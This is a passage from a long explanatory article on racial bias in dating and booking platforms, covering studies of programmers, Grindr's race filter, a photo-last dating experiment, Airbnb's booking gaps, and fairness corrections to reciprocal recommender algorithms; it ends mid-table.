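A simple reminder about bias made the programs more accurate, but mainly because their predictions became less scattered. Suppose three engineers' programs misjudge a woman's score by −30, −10 and +10 points without the reminder, and by −15, −10 and −5 points with it. The average size of the error falls from about 17 points to 10, but the programs still underrate her by 10 points on average. A company that measured only accuracy would think the reminder had worked, even though the programs still underrated women by as much on average.

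Programmers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs turned out worse than the programs of those who got only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in the registration that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply new techniques.

The success of those who understood the guide is also hard to interpret. The researchers decided at random who received it, but not who understood it. Engineers who can follow a technical paper may be better programmers, and some might have reduced the bias without the guide. The others may have failed because they were weaker programmers, or because they lost time on a method they could not get to work. Either way, a company probably cannot rely on guidance alone. It could build the correction into the tools its developers already use, so that nobody has to implement it from a description.

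### From a maths test to a dating app

Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to the setting, so they may not carry over to racial bias on dating apps. The audit switched applicants' gender, the skewed sample disadvantaged women and the implicit association test was about gender, so the experiment did not measure racial bias in the programs. Engineers could also see each person's gender in the data, while race on a dating app often enters through proxies, which are harder to spot.

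A maths test also produces real scores that do not depend on the skewed sample, so they can be used to show that a program underrates women. A dating algorithm, however, can be accurate when it reproduces users' racial preferences, so better data would not necessarily remove the bias. Removing the bias therefore earned engineers a better grade in the experiment, but it may lower the measured accuracy of a dating app's predictions.

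More importantly, the researchers chose the data, whereas a company's own developers largely create theirs by deciding how profiles appear, which actions count as interest and how quickly people can choose. Agan, Davenport and colleagues point out in *Automating Automaticity* that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow, deliberate ones, and that algorithms learn from past choices without information about how people made them. An interface built for fast swiping may therefore produce more biased training data than one that makes people read a profile first.

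Suppose the imaginary app's users are making snap choices when they like 30 per cent of their own group and 20 per cent of the other, and that with more time they would still like 30 per cent of their own group but 26 per cent of the other. An A profile would then get a like from 29.6 per cent of viewers and a B profile from 26.4 per cent, so the B profile would be 89 per cent as popular as the A profile, up from 72 per cent. The users and the developers are the same in both cases. An engineer who received only the records from the fast version would conclude that the bias came from the data, although a colleague's design decision had caused more than half of it.

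The experiment is therefore good evidence that replacing one engineer with another does little to reduce bias if the data and the goal stay the same. It does not show that developers as a group have little influence, because it held fixed the decisions that give them most of their influence.

### Attitudes, responsibility and goals

Developers' attitudes may still affect whether they try to correct bias. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *‘It wasn’t me’*, ran an online experiment with 263 programmers in the United States. Each read one of two short texts, chosen at random. One claimed that leading experts see a programmer's main role as technical and leave fairness to others, while the other claimed that experts see the role as both technical and ethical. The programmers then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate statements about whether they would correct bias in AI.

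Programmers who read that they shared the responsibility scored 5.36 on average, and the others averaged 4.72. Nearly all of the difference came from programmers who were more accepting of inequality between social groups, measured by their agreement with statements such as "It is unjust to try to make groups equal."

| Acceptance of inequality | Told that fairness is others' job | Told that they share responsibility |
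|---|---|---|
| Higher | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Lower | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The message about responsibility cut the gap between the two kinds of programmer by nearly two thirds, from 1.90 points to 0.68. The "higher" half included many people who leaned towards equality, because the researchers split the sample at its median, which was 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Women were less accepting of inequality than men, averaging 2.00 against 3.19. This somewhat supports the argument from demographics, since a mostly male team would probably include more people who see no need to correct bias. But the five-minute survey measured only what programmers said they would do, right after they had read what experts expected of them, and some may have repeated that message. Cowgill and colleagues looked at finished programs and found that women's were no less biased than men's, so good intentions may not be enough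 when the data are skewed and the correction is difficult.

The results suggest that managers can influence developers' intentions without replacing anyone. Facebook provides evidence about goals from a real product. Meta's correction reliably reduced racial variance in test ads with the housing label, where a court was supervising a target, but seemed to do little under the job and credit labels, which had no such target. The target is an obvious explanation for this difference, while the composition of Meta's staff is an unlikely one, since the same system was used in both cases.

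That comparison doesn't show who would have set the goal without a lawsuit. West and colleagues want more people of colour both among engineers and in senior positions, and their argument is more plausible for senior positions. A junior developer can rarely decide that a company should accept fewer clicks or matches for the sake of a minority, but an executive can. Neither experiment on programmers included executives.

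In trying to reduce bias, companies seem to have focused more on hiring than on data. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI startups in early 2021. Of the 160 in their main analysis, 69 per cent had hired a woman or minority programmer, but only 46 per cent had considered diversity when selecting training data, and 27 per cent had offered training on unconscious bias. If the Columbia result holds more widely, many of these firms were neglecting the step most likely to reduce bias, which is choosing more diverse training data.

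The comparison is rough. A firm could report that it had hired a woman or minority programmer on the basis of one employee, and some of the startups may not use data about people. Only 6 per cent of the firms contacted replied, and firms interested in ethics may have been more willing to reply. Bessen and colleagues did not measure bias in the firms' products, so the survey cannot show whether the startups that had hired more diverse programmers built fairer systems.

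### What is missing for dating companies

None of the studies of OkCupid, Tinder, Hinge, Coffee Meets Bagel or Breeze discussed so far links the make-up of a company's staff to how well users of different races fare on its app. Williams's book combines technical analysis with user interviews and history, according to Harvard Gazette's *How dating sites automate racism* (2024). Such evidence, like Monier's interviews, can show that an app serves Black women badly, but not that a different team would have served them better.

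Comparing companies would not settle the question either, because there are few large dating apps, several belong to Match Group, and they differ in their users, filters and prices as well as their staff. A company that hired more minority developers might also have already cared more about minority users, which could improve its app whoever wrote the code.

An experiment like the one at Columbia could separate these factors. Researchers could give teams of different composition the same dating records, let each team choose its own goal, tests and ranking method, and then compare each racial group's exposure and expected matches under the finished systems. This would test blind spots and the choice of goals, which the maths task left out. It would not show who notices problems after launch, because the systems would have no real users to complain.

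Such an experiment would be expensive. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two kinds of team, by the same statistical standard, researchers would need about 175 teams of each kind (2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174). With three people per team, that is 1,050 engineers, more than twice as many as took part at Columbia. Cowgill's (2026) CV, from May of that year, lists no follow-up that uses teams or tests for racial bias.

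## Grindr, Airbnb and a simulated dating site: removing or delaying signs of race

A company can also change what users see when choosing between people, without changing its staff, data or ranking. It can remove the race filter, so that nobody can exclude a whole group with one setting, or it can delay showing the photo and name that reveal a person's race. In 2020 Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, promised to remove its race filter. Researchers at Harvard tested delaying photos and names on a simulated dating site, and Airbnb, the holiday-rental marketplace, has done something similar with guests' photos.

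### The argument against race filters

Hutson and colleagues made a widely reported case against race filters in their 2018 review of 25 leading iPhone dating apps. They recorded how each app let users search, sort and filter, and whether it put pictures or text first. HuffPost (2018) describes the apps as the top-grossing in autumn 2017, but the South China Morning Post describes them as the most installed.

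Hutson and colleagues mainly object that a race filter removes people before the user has seen anything else about them. "Serendipity is lost when people are able to filter other people out," Jevan Hutson says in *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends* (Lefkowitz, 2018). Users never meet the people they would have liked despite their stated preference. Listing race beside age and distance may also make sorting people by race seem ordinary. Hutson and colleagues cite research in which men who used such apps heavily were more accepting of racial exclusion in dating. This is weak evidence that the apps cause harm, because men who already accepted racial exclusion may have used the apps more.

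One proposal is to give users other ways to describe themselves. 9Monsters, a Japanese gay dating app, sorts its users into nine fictional monster types, which may draw attention away from race. But the types correspond to weight and height, so the app replaces one physical category with another. Hornet, another gay dating app, bans any mention of race or racial preferences in profiles. The ban spares users from reading insults but doesn't affect whom they choose.

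### Grindr's promise, and the users who wanted the filter

Grindr's filter let paying users screen out others by labels such as "Asian", "Black" and "Latino", according to Monash Lens' *Grindr is deleting its 'ethnicity filter'*. The company was already considering removing it in 2018. On 29 May 2020 Grindr tweeted "Demand justice" in support of the Black Lives Matter protests, and users replied with demands to remove the filter, one of which got 1,000 retweets. On 1 June Grindr announced that it would drop the filter "from our next release", as Attitude's *Grindr ‘to remove ethnicity filter’ following criticism* (2020) reported. The removal took longer than announced, and later in June the BBC counted five updates that still contained the filter, according to Inverse's *Grindr said it wouldn't allow filtering by ethnicity but still does* (2020).

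Business Insider reported that some users of colour opposed the removal because it would make it harder for them to find one another. The Business Standard's *Grindr to remove 'ethnicity filter' after years of complaints* describes a man at a club night for Black and Asian people who showed a reporter that no Black men appeared on his screen until he filtered out the white men.

A group's small share of users can be enough to produce that experience. Suppose an app shows each user the 50 nearest people, and 4 per cent of its users are Black. A screen will show two Black men on average, and about one screen in eight will show none (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13). With a filter, the app can fill all 50 places with Black men from a wider area. A white user who wants to meet other white men hardly needs a filter, because nearly everyone he sees is already white. The filter therefore saves a minority user far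 more searching than it saves a majority user.

Some minority users also prefer their own group for reasons unrelated to looking down on others. Some Black people, for example, prefer Black partners because they want to avoid racism from people of other races. Banks, Monier and Samuel (2025), in *What's algorithms got to do with it?*, found that Black women looked for Black partners on dating apps and that the apps' algorithms could make this harder.

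### Which apps still have a race filter

Most large American dating apps had a race filter in 2022, when Hwang and colleagues checked eleven platforms by hand. Hinge, OkCupid, Plenty of Fish, Zoosk, Coffee Meets Bagel and Black People Meet offered one, as did Bumble, Match.com and eHarmony, but only to paying users on those last three. Tinder and MeetMe had none. Some may have changed since then.

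In 2026 Hinge still lets users state an ethnicity preference and make it a dealbreaker. Bumble now has an ethnicity preference among its basic filters in the United States and Canada. It added this filter because members had said it was hard to find people of a similar ethnicity or culture, according to Bumble's *Improve your experience*. Users must state their own ethnicity before setting a preference. The app then prioritizes people from their chosen groups but may still show others, according to Bumble's *Setting your ethnicity preferences*.

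This softer setting is a compromise between keeping the filter and removing it, though in a big city it may work much like the filter. If 600 people nearby belong to the groups a user prefers and the user looks at 20 profiles a day, it will take a month to reach anyone else. In a small town with 40 such people, the user will see others on the third day.

About 23 per cent of the online daters in Hwang and colleagues' 2022 survey said they had used a race filter, compared with 59 per cent for age and 47 per cent for distance. Black respondents were about 7 percentage points more likely to have used one than white respondents with similar characteristics, though this difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The researchers did not ask which races people had selected, so it is unclear how many users were looking for their own group and how many were excluding a particular one.

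### What happens when a filter disappears

Nobody appears to have published data on how removing a race filter affected users of Grindr or any other app. The nearest evidence comes from the relationship histories in Hwang and colleagues' survey. In sparsely populated states, people who had used a race filter were 28 percentage points more likely to have a same-race partner if they had met online than if they had met offline. People who had not used one were 5 points less likely to have a same-race partner if they had met online. The 33-point difference between the groups is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 4 to 62 points). In densely populated states, filter use made no detectable difference.

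These figures do not show what removing the race filter would do. People who use it care more about race to begin with, and without it they could still reject the same people one at a time. The survey also didn't establish whether respondents had the filter on when they met a particular partner.

Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) simulated the removal instead, in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*. They wanted to explore a disagreement between Hutson and colleagues, who think redesigning apps can increase interracial dating, and Ashton Anderson and colleagues, who doubted in an earlier study that more opportunities to meet would be enough. The simulation starts with 300 artificial users of two races and adds four more on each of 2,000 simulated days. Each user filters by the trait that matters most to them, looks at up to 30 profiles or messages a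 day, and gives up after too many unsuccessful searches. Users' preferences change as they date and as they absorb the norms around them.

Removing the race filter while keeping all the others raised the interracial share of long-term relationships from 10.5 to 18.3 per cent. But the total number of long-term relationships fell by almost 20 per cent, because many users found it harder to find someone they wanted. For every 100 relationships before the change, there were about 80 afterwards:

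| Long-term relationships | With race filter | Without race filter |
|---|---|---|
| Interracial | 10.5 | about 14.6 |
| Same-race | 89.5 | about 65.4 |
| Total | 100 | about 80 |

The simulated society gained about four interracial couples and lost 24 same-race ones, so about half of the rise in the interracial share came from the loss of same-race couples. A company that reported only the share would make the change look much more successful than it was.

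A milder change let users still filter by a trait but also showed them people who had left that trait blank on their profiles. This raised the interracial share by 3.4 points, and fewer users gave up searching than when the filter was removed. Removing the race filter also had less effect when race was closely correlated with other traits that users could filter by, because those traits then acted as proxies for race.

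The sizes of these effects depend on the model's assumptions, so they are poor forecasts for a real app. For example, Ionescu and colleagues left matching algorithms out of the model. They also measured the number of interracial couples, which is different from how well minority users fare. As they point out, members of an oppressed group can have good reasons to want a partner from their own group.

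On an app with a ranking algorithm, removing the filter could backfire, because the filter keeps the most prejudiced users' choices out of the training data. Suppose that 30 of every 100 viewers filter out group B, and that the other 70 like 30 per cent of the B profiles they see. With the filter, a B profile gets 21 likes from 70 showings, or 30 per cent. If the company removes the filter and the 30 viewers go on rejecting everyone in group B, the same profile gets 21 likes from 100 showings, or 21 per cent. An app that ranks profiles by their like rate will then move the B profile down for everyone, including the 70 viewers who never filtered out group B.

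### Putting the photo last

Racial bias can also influence the choices of people who would never use a race filter. In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos (2022) tested whether showing profile photos later would reduce this bias. They recruited unpaid volunteers online and analysed the choices of 1,907 adults on a simulated dating site.

Participants first answered questions about an ideal partner, such as whether that person should enjoy camping, and could mark any question as unimportant. Each participant then judged 15 fictitious profiles, five each of Asian, Black and white people. The researchers paired computer-generated faces with names that suggested the same race. They chose faces that other people had rated about equally attractive, so differences in participants' choices were unlikely to be due to one group having better-looking photos.

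Each profile contained ten answers. The five profiles in each racial group had two, four, six, eight and ten answers, respectively, to questions that mattered to the participant, and all of these were the answers the participant wanted. Every Black profile therefore had a white counterpart that was equally suitable by the participant's own standards.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the site. Two used ordinary swiping, with the photo and name on top, and one of these also showed a match score. The third let people decide, then revealed the match score and asked them to decide again. The fourth put the answers first and the photo and name last. The fifth combined the changes in the third and fourth.

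For each pair of equally suitable profiles, Ma and Gajos recorded 1 if the participant liked only the white person, −1 if the participant liked only the Black person, and 0 if the participant treated them alike. After making their choices, 1,338 participants said that race had not been an important factor. These are their average scores:

| Participants | Ordinary swiping | Photo and name last | Chance to reconsider | Both changes |
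|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Men looking for men | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Men looking for women | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Women looking for men | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Women looking for women | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

With ordinary swiping, the average was 0.043, which means the white person came out ahead about four more times than the Black person in 100 pairs. Putting the photo and name last reduced the average to 0.012, or about one more time per 100 pairs. The odds ratio was 0.78, where 1 would mean no change. Ma and Gajos call this effect "very small", though it was statistically significant.

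Two percentages in the paper do not fit these averages. Participants using ordinary swiping reportedly chose only the white profile 25.27 per cent of the time and only the Black profile 15.13 per cent of the time, which would make the average about 0.10, more than twice the reported 0.043. The figures for likes support the lower number, since participants liked 62 per cent of white profiles and 58 per cent of Black ones. The mismatch may arise because the two percentages include people who said race did matter to them. Those people averaged 0.23 and made up about 30 per cent of the participants who used ordinary swiping, so the average for everyone would be 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10.

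With the photo last, likes for Black profiles rose from 58 to 65 per cent and likes for white profiles rose from 62 to 66 per cent, so the gap narrowed without either group losing likes. Meta's correction for housing ads, by contrast, sometimes narrowed a gap by showing the ad less often to both groups.

It's less clear why the change worked. Participants were only slightly slower, spending a median of 15.0 seconds on each profile instead of 13.9. With ordinary swiping, they were a little more likely to open a white person's full profile than a Black person's, but this difference disappeared when the photo came last. The order of the information may therefore matter more than the time people take, although the experiment did not test the two separately.

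Asking people to reconsider produced no significant improvement, and neither did combining it with the photo-last design. Ma and Gajos suggest the combination was too tedious. These versions also had about half as many participants as the photo-last version, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

The photo-last design had a significant effect on men but not on women. The average for women was already close to zero, but it combines women looking for men, who favoured white profiles, with women looking for women, who favoured Black ones. Both groups moved towards zero when the photo came last, so the design may have made some women's choices more even without changing the average.

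The result for people who said race mattered is also uncertain, because the sample included only 569 of them. Ma and Gajos conclude that the design did not affect this group, but it may have. The estimated odds ratio was 0.77, almost the same as for everyone else, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.06.

A real app would probably see a different effect. More than half the participants had never used a dating site, and nobody in the experiment could expect a date. The answers in the profiles also never conflicted with the participants' own on anything important, so those who read the answers first always read encouraging ones before they saw the face. Real profiles contain disappointing answers too. Ma and Gajos add that swiping through pictures is more entertaining than reading, so an app that put photos last might lose users. They suggest using the design only where it would help most,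 or starting with pictures of a person's hobbies. The app Taffy already hides photos until two people have had a conversation.

### Airbnb's booking gap

Since 2018, Airbnb hosts have seen a guest's profile picture only after accepting the booking. The company says this "slightly reduced" the gap in booking success between Black and white guests.

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure racial gaps in the United States. According to Fortune (2022), it judged perceived race from first names and profile photos because it wanted to know how others might see a guest. It analyses the results only in aggregate and does not attach the judgements to people's accounts, as Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) explains. The first figures came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares them with figures for 2023,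 which appear to be the latest the company has published.

| Perceived race of guest | Successful bookings, 2021 | Successful bookings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |

Between 2021 and 2023, the gap between Black and white guests' success rates narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4, which Airbnb describes as nearly a halving. But failure rates fell for both groups, and the relative difference between them shrank much less. In 2021, 8.6 per cent of Black guests' attempts failed, compared with 5.9 per cent of white guests' attempts, so the rate for Black guests was 46 per cent higher. In 2023 the rates were 5.2 and 3.8 per cent, a difference of 37 per cent.

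Hiding photos cannot explain this improvement, because hosts had already stopped seeing them by 2021. Airbnb credits other changes, including one to Instant Book, which lets guests reserve without a host's approval. Some hosts had limited it to guests recommended by all their earlier hosts, and Airbnb replaced this condition with a broader test of a good record. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that hosts left fewer unanswered. Airbnb did not publish a comparison with guests or hosts unaffected by these changes, so the effect of each change is unknown.

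The gap that remained after 2018 shows that race can still matter when the photo is hidden. Airbnb found that Black and Latino guests were less likely to have reviews from earlier stays, and that guests with reviews were more likely to get a booking. Suppose hosts accept 97 per cent of guests with reviews and 90 per cent of those without, and that 80 per cent of white guests but only 60 per cent of Black guests have reviews. Hosts would then accept 95.6 per cent of white guests and 94.2 per cent of Black guests. This 1.4-point gap would arise even if no host knew or cared about anyone's race. Airbnb has since made it easier for people who travel with the person booking to get reviews.

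A dating app could hide photos, as Airbnb does, but it couldn't copy Instant Book, which works by removing the host's decision, because a date requires both people's consent. Appearance is also a legitimate consideration in choosing a partner but not in renting out a room, so hiding photos is a greater loss to a dating app's users than to Airbnb's.

### Should a company influence intimate choices?

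The strongest argument for leaving users alone is that people may choose their partners for any reason or none, and a company has no standing to decide which of its customers' desires need improving. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) considers whether racial preferences in dating are like tastes in music, which nobody asks Spotify to correct. Intervention can also hurt the people it is meant to help. If an app shows Black users to people who would have filtered them out, some of those people may send them abuse.

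Defenders of intervention reply that an app already influences its users, because its designers must decide which profile comes first, how large the photo is and whether race appears in the menu. An academic study quoted in Global Dating Insights' *From Academia* calls companies' reluctance to intervene a "fundamental misapprehension", because it assumes that desires exist independently of an app's design and the surrounding culture. *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* (Hutson, 2019) concludes that platforms cannot remain neutral. Apryl Williams told the Harvard Gazette that people should ask whether their preferences are neutral or come from the wider culture.

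An OkCupid experiment shows how strongly an app can influence its users. When the site told some pairs that they were highly compatible, although its algorithm considered them a bad match, they became more likely to have a successful conversation. Critics of intervention can also cite this experiment, because OkCupid deceived its users and because a company that can influence desire to make dating fairer can use the same power to maximize its income.

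An app cannot avoid influencing people, but not every kind of influence is acceptable. Hutson and colleagues want designs that change patterns of dating without overriding users' decisions. Jessie Taft, a co-author, told HuffPost that they did not want to stop users from dating the people they wanted to, but did want to ensure that minority users were not "excluded, abused, or stereotyped as a result". Putting a photo last meets this standard because users still see everything and decide for themselves. Removing a filter fits it less well, though users can still reject anyone they see.

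Ma and Gajos also argue that racial preferences are a matter of justice because they follow an existing hierarchy. They cite a study of gay men in which 97 per cent of Asian men, 90 per cent of Latino men and 88 per cent of Black men stated a preference for white men. Purely individual tastes would be unlikely to be so similar. They find a Black person's preference for Black partners less troubling because it goes against the hierarchy.

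This distinction is hard to turn into a setting because an app cannot detect why someone uses a filter. It could let only minority users filter by race, but that would mean treating customers differently because of their race, which is the legal problem Breeze worried about. A rule that let all users select only their own group would treat everyone alike and help Black users find one another, but it would also let white users exclude everybody else.

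The photo-last design is easier to defend because it affects people who say they do not want race to influence them. It helps them act on their stated aims, so the objection about autonomy is much weaker. But participants were asked about race only after they had chosen, and some may have been reluctant to admit that it mattered, which weakens this defense.

The photo-last design is the easiest remedy to defend, but if it had no effect on people who said race mattered, it would reduce the average bias across all users by only about a fifth. In the experiment, those people were about five times as biased as the others and accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the total bias under ordinary swiping.

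## Corrections to the ranking itself, tested on dating data

Putting the photo last changes how people judge a profile, but not which profiles they see. A company can also correct the ranking itself by changing how the algorithm learns, how it orders a list or how often each person must appear. Researchers have tested several such corrections on records from dating sites, but rarely by comparing racial groups. Most of the evidence concerns groups defined by gender, sexual behaviour or popularity, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a correction on dating data that include users' race or ethnicity.

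*Fairness in Reciprocal Recommendations* (Zheng and colleagues, 2018) was an early test that used speed-dating data and dealt with gender. *Leveraging Opposite Gender Interaction Ratio as a Path towards Fairness* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites it as an attempt to even out the quality of recommendations that men and women receive. Paraschakis and Nilsson (2020) also used speed-dating data, but they considered race and religion. They wanted each dater's list to fit that dater's own preferences, not to serve all races equally well. Speed dating suits this research because people meet partners whom no algorithm picked for them, but the data sets are small.

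### Re-weighting: making a small group count for more

A recommender learns by adjusting itself to reduce its errors on past choices. If nine tenths of the users belong to one group, most of the adjustments will suit that group. Re-weighting gives some training examples more influence, so that a small group has more effect on the adjustments.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on data from Líbímseti, a Czech dating site where about 221,000 users had given each other 17.4 million ratings. The data included many users' gender but not their race. The researchers grouped users by the share of their ratings that went to people of the opposite gender, as a rough indicator of sexual orientation. That share was below a third in one group, between one and two thirds in another, and above two thirds in the largest.

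The software listed 20 people for each user, and the researchers counted how many of them the user had given the top rating in records held back from training. All three recommenders were most accurate for the largest group. To express the gap as one number, the researchers averaged the differences in accuracy between pairs of groups and divided by the average accuracy. If three groups had accuracies of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the differences would be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, with an average of 0.067. Dividing that by the average accuracy of 0.20 gives an unfairness score of 0.33.

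The correction multiplies each user's influence on training by a weight:

Weight = 1 ÷ (number of users in the group)^p

On the imaginary app with 900 A members and 100 B members on each side, each choice by a B member would count nine times as much as one by an A member if p = 1, and three times as much if p = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues chose p separately for each recommender, stopping before accuracy fell sharply.

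| Recommender | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.545 | 0.445 | −0.2% |
| NGCF | 0.569 | 0.430 | −4.1% |
| CAGCN* | 0.564 | 0.535 | −1.0% |

Matrix factorisation, an older method, represents each person as a short list of numbers. The other two methods are neural networks that also trace chains of who rated whom. Re-weighting made matrix factorisation considerably fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, but it barely improved the fairness of CAGCN*, the newest method. It reduced the gap between groups without coming close to closing it, since even in the best result the typical gap was 43 per cent of average accuracy.

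If the groups were racial, the method would help most when an algorithm misjudges a minority because it has too little data about them, as with the underestimated B members in the Breeze section. It would help less when a low score correctly reflects other users' tastes. The method also requires knowing each user's group. Zhao and colleagues could identify their groups from the ratings, but a dating company would need racial labels or estimates of users' race.

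Zhao and colleagues rejected training a separate recommender for each group because the smaller groups would have even less data to learn from, and because people may like someone from another group.

### Re-ranking: correcting the finished list

Re-ranking reorders a recommender's list without changing how the recommender is trained. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the recommenders reproduced the largest group's preferences more accurately than those of other groups. If women made up 40 per cent of the people a user had chosen but 70 per cent of the user's list, they counted a mismatch of 0.30.

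Their program takes the recommender's 100 best candidates for a user and builds a list of 20, one person at a time. At each step it adds the candidate who gives the list the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × predicted appeal of the list − λ × gender mismatch

At λ = 0, the ranking depends only on predicted appeal. As λ rose, fairness and accuracy both improved for all three recommenders. The smaller groups had the most to gain because their lists had fit them worst, while the largest group lost little. Applying re-ranking to the re-weighted recommenders gave the fairest results but was slightly less accurate than re-ranking alone.

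This is encouraging, but the method gives people more of what they chose before, so it carries their racial preferences into later lists. Suppose the imaginary app shows profiles at random for one round, and people prefer their own group as in the original worked example. B members would make up 6.9 per cent of the people A viewers like and 14.3 per cent of the people B viewers like. If the app builds its next lists in those proportions, the average B profile gets 7.6 showings, compared with 10 under random display and none under ranking by general popularity.

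If the app then builds the next lists to match the likes from these lists, the B share falls to 4.7 per cent for A viewers and rises to 20 per cent for B viewers. Each further round widens the gap, although nobody's taste has changed. Re-ranking of this kind would help a Black woman who wants to meet Black men and whose app keeps showing her too few of them. It would not help her meet men who have rarely liked Black women, partly because they have rarely seen any.

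### A minimum number of showings

A more direct remedy is to set limits on exposure. Suppose the imaginary app must show every profile at least five times. The rule doesn't depend on race, so the app needs no data on ethnicity to apply it, but under ranking by general popularity only the B profiles fall short. Showing each of them five times takes 500 of the 10,000 places in the lists that one side receives.

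Who sees them affects how many matches this loses. The table covers both versions of the example, one in which members prefer their own group and one in which everyone shares the same ranking. The first column of figures counts matches that begin with viewers on one side. The other columns count each member's matches from the lists on both sides.

| | Total matches | Per B member | Per A member |
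|---|---|---|---|
| **Own-group preference** | | | |
| No minimum | 850 | 0.40 | 1.84 |
| Minimum, random viewers | 830 | 0.65 | 1.77 |
| Minimum, B viewers only | 875 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| **Shared ranking** | | | |
| No minimum | 870 | 0.60 | 1.87 |
| Minimum, random viewers | 855.5 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Minimum, B viewers only | 860 | 0.70 | 1.83 |

If users prefer their own group, replacing an A profile with a B profile in an A viewer's list lowers the chance of a match from 0.09 to 0.04. The same swap in a B viewer's list raises it from 0.04 to 0.09. If the app picks viewers at random, 450 of the 500 showings go to A viewers and 50 to B viewers, so it loses 20 matches, or 2.4 per cent. If it sends all 500 to B viewers, it gains 25 matches. A minimum can therefore raise the total number of matches if the original ranking was poor.

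Under a shared ranking, every placement of the B profiles reduces matches, though never by more than 2 per cent. Showing them to B viewers loses the fewest matches, but it also helps B members least. An engineer told to meet the minimum with the smallest loss of matches would choose this placement, which would separate the two groups a little more.

Tomita and Yokoyama replace a fixed minimum with a standard from economics called envy-freeness. One user envies another if they would get more matches with the other's positions in people's lists. To reduce envy, their method maximises the product of users' expected matches, known as Nash social welfare, instead of the sum. One user with almost no expected matches greatly lowers the product, so maximising it discourages rankings that neglect anyone.

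In the earlier example of one viewer and two candidates, always putting the more appealing candidate on top produced slightly more total matches than alternating. But alternating gives a higher product of the two candidates' matches, at 0.75 × 0.675 ≈ 0.506 compared with 1 × 0.45 = 0.45. Alternating equally is the best possible split by this standard. It removes the envy, but the matches remain unequal because the viewer still likes one candidate a little more.

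Tomita and Yokoyama tested the method on synthetic data, stored data from a Japanese dating platform and data from a speed-dating experiment. Maximising total matches produced considerable unfairness. The product method reduced envy almost to zero while keeping the number of matches competitive, and an adjustable version lets a company choose how to balance total matches against envy. The method compares individuals, so it needs no racial labels but doesn't directly measure whether a racial gap has closed.

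Spreading exposure can also go too far. In later work, Tomita distinguishes the direct effect of a user's own list of recommendations from the indirect effect of other people's lists, which determine how many rivals the user has. Users can see the direct effect but hardly ever the indirect one, so someone whose list gets worse for other people's benefit will notice only that their own recommendations have got worse.

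Tomita's method, MODE, searches for a set of recommendation lists in which each user's list is the best available to them, given everyone else's. Crowding makes popular people less valuable recommendations, because they may not read every message. Suppose a popular woman would like a man with probability 0.6, but four men she prefers have already written to her and she looks at the fifth message only one time in five. His chance with her is then 0.12. A woman who would like him with probability 0.3 and has no other messages is a better suggestion for him. In tests on synthetic data and data from a large dating platform, MODE achieved a higher expected number of matches than the alternatives. Some redistribution of exposure therefore seems to be in viewers' own interest, at least where popular users get more messages than they can read.

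### Making recommendations mutual

In their analysis of the Breeze case, De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss a simpler rule that Pizzato and Silvestrini proposed in 2011. If the app shows A to B, it must also show B to A. On an ordinary app, a popular person can appear in thousands of lists but receive only a handful of profiles. Under this rule, people are shown to exactly as many users as they are shown profiles, so if nobody receives more than ten profiles a day, nobody is shown to more than ten people a day.

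This caps the exposure of popular users but does not guarantee unpopular users any. Suppose everyone on the imaginary app likes A profiles more, and the app does not introduce pairs with a match probability below 0.05. The A members can fill all ten places in one another's lists. Pairs of B members have a probability of 0.04, which is below the threshold, so B members receive no profiles and appear in no lists, even though no one has exceeded the cap.

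De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that a minimum number of appearances does follow if the app must also give each active user a certain number of recommendations. If everyone receives exactly ten recommendations, everyone appears exactly ten times, and the app again needs no data on ethnicity.

Even with equal exposure, one group can get more matches than the other, and the groups can remain separate. Under the shared ranking, one introduction between two A members and one between two B members yield 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 expected matches. Rearranging the same four people into two mixed pairs yields 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. An app that maximises matches under the mutual rule will therefore introduce people only within their own group, giving each A member 0.9 expected matches from ten introductions and each B member 0.4. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that further research has to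 show how well the rule works for less popular users. They also mention a method by Xia and colleagues that prioritises people with a low estimated chance of matching, which increases exposure for unpopular users instead of only capping it for popular ones.

### Correcting the record of past choices

All of these methods take the logged likes and skips as they are. Kawamura and colleagues instead apply the correction mentioned in the opening section, which weights each outcome by one divided by the estimated chance that the app would display the pair. They train the recommender to minimise:

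Σ (weight × error) ÷ Σ weight

Suppose the app shows one profile to half of all suitable viewers and another to one in twenty. Each response to the first gets a weight of 2 and each response to the second a weight of 20, so the few people who saw the second profile stand in for the many who didn't. But this means a single accidental swipe on a rarely shown profile can have a very large influence. To keep a few extreme records from dominating, Kawamura and colleagues cap the weights at 50 and divide by their total.

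They compared the method with a standard reciprocal recommender that ignores display:

| Data | Accuracy of ranking | Users who appear in anyone's top ten | Inequality of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
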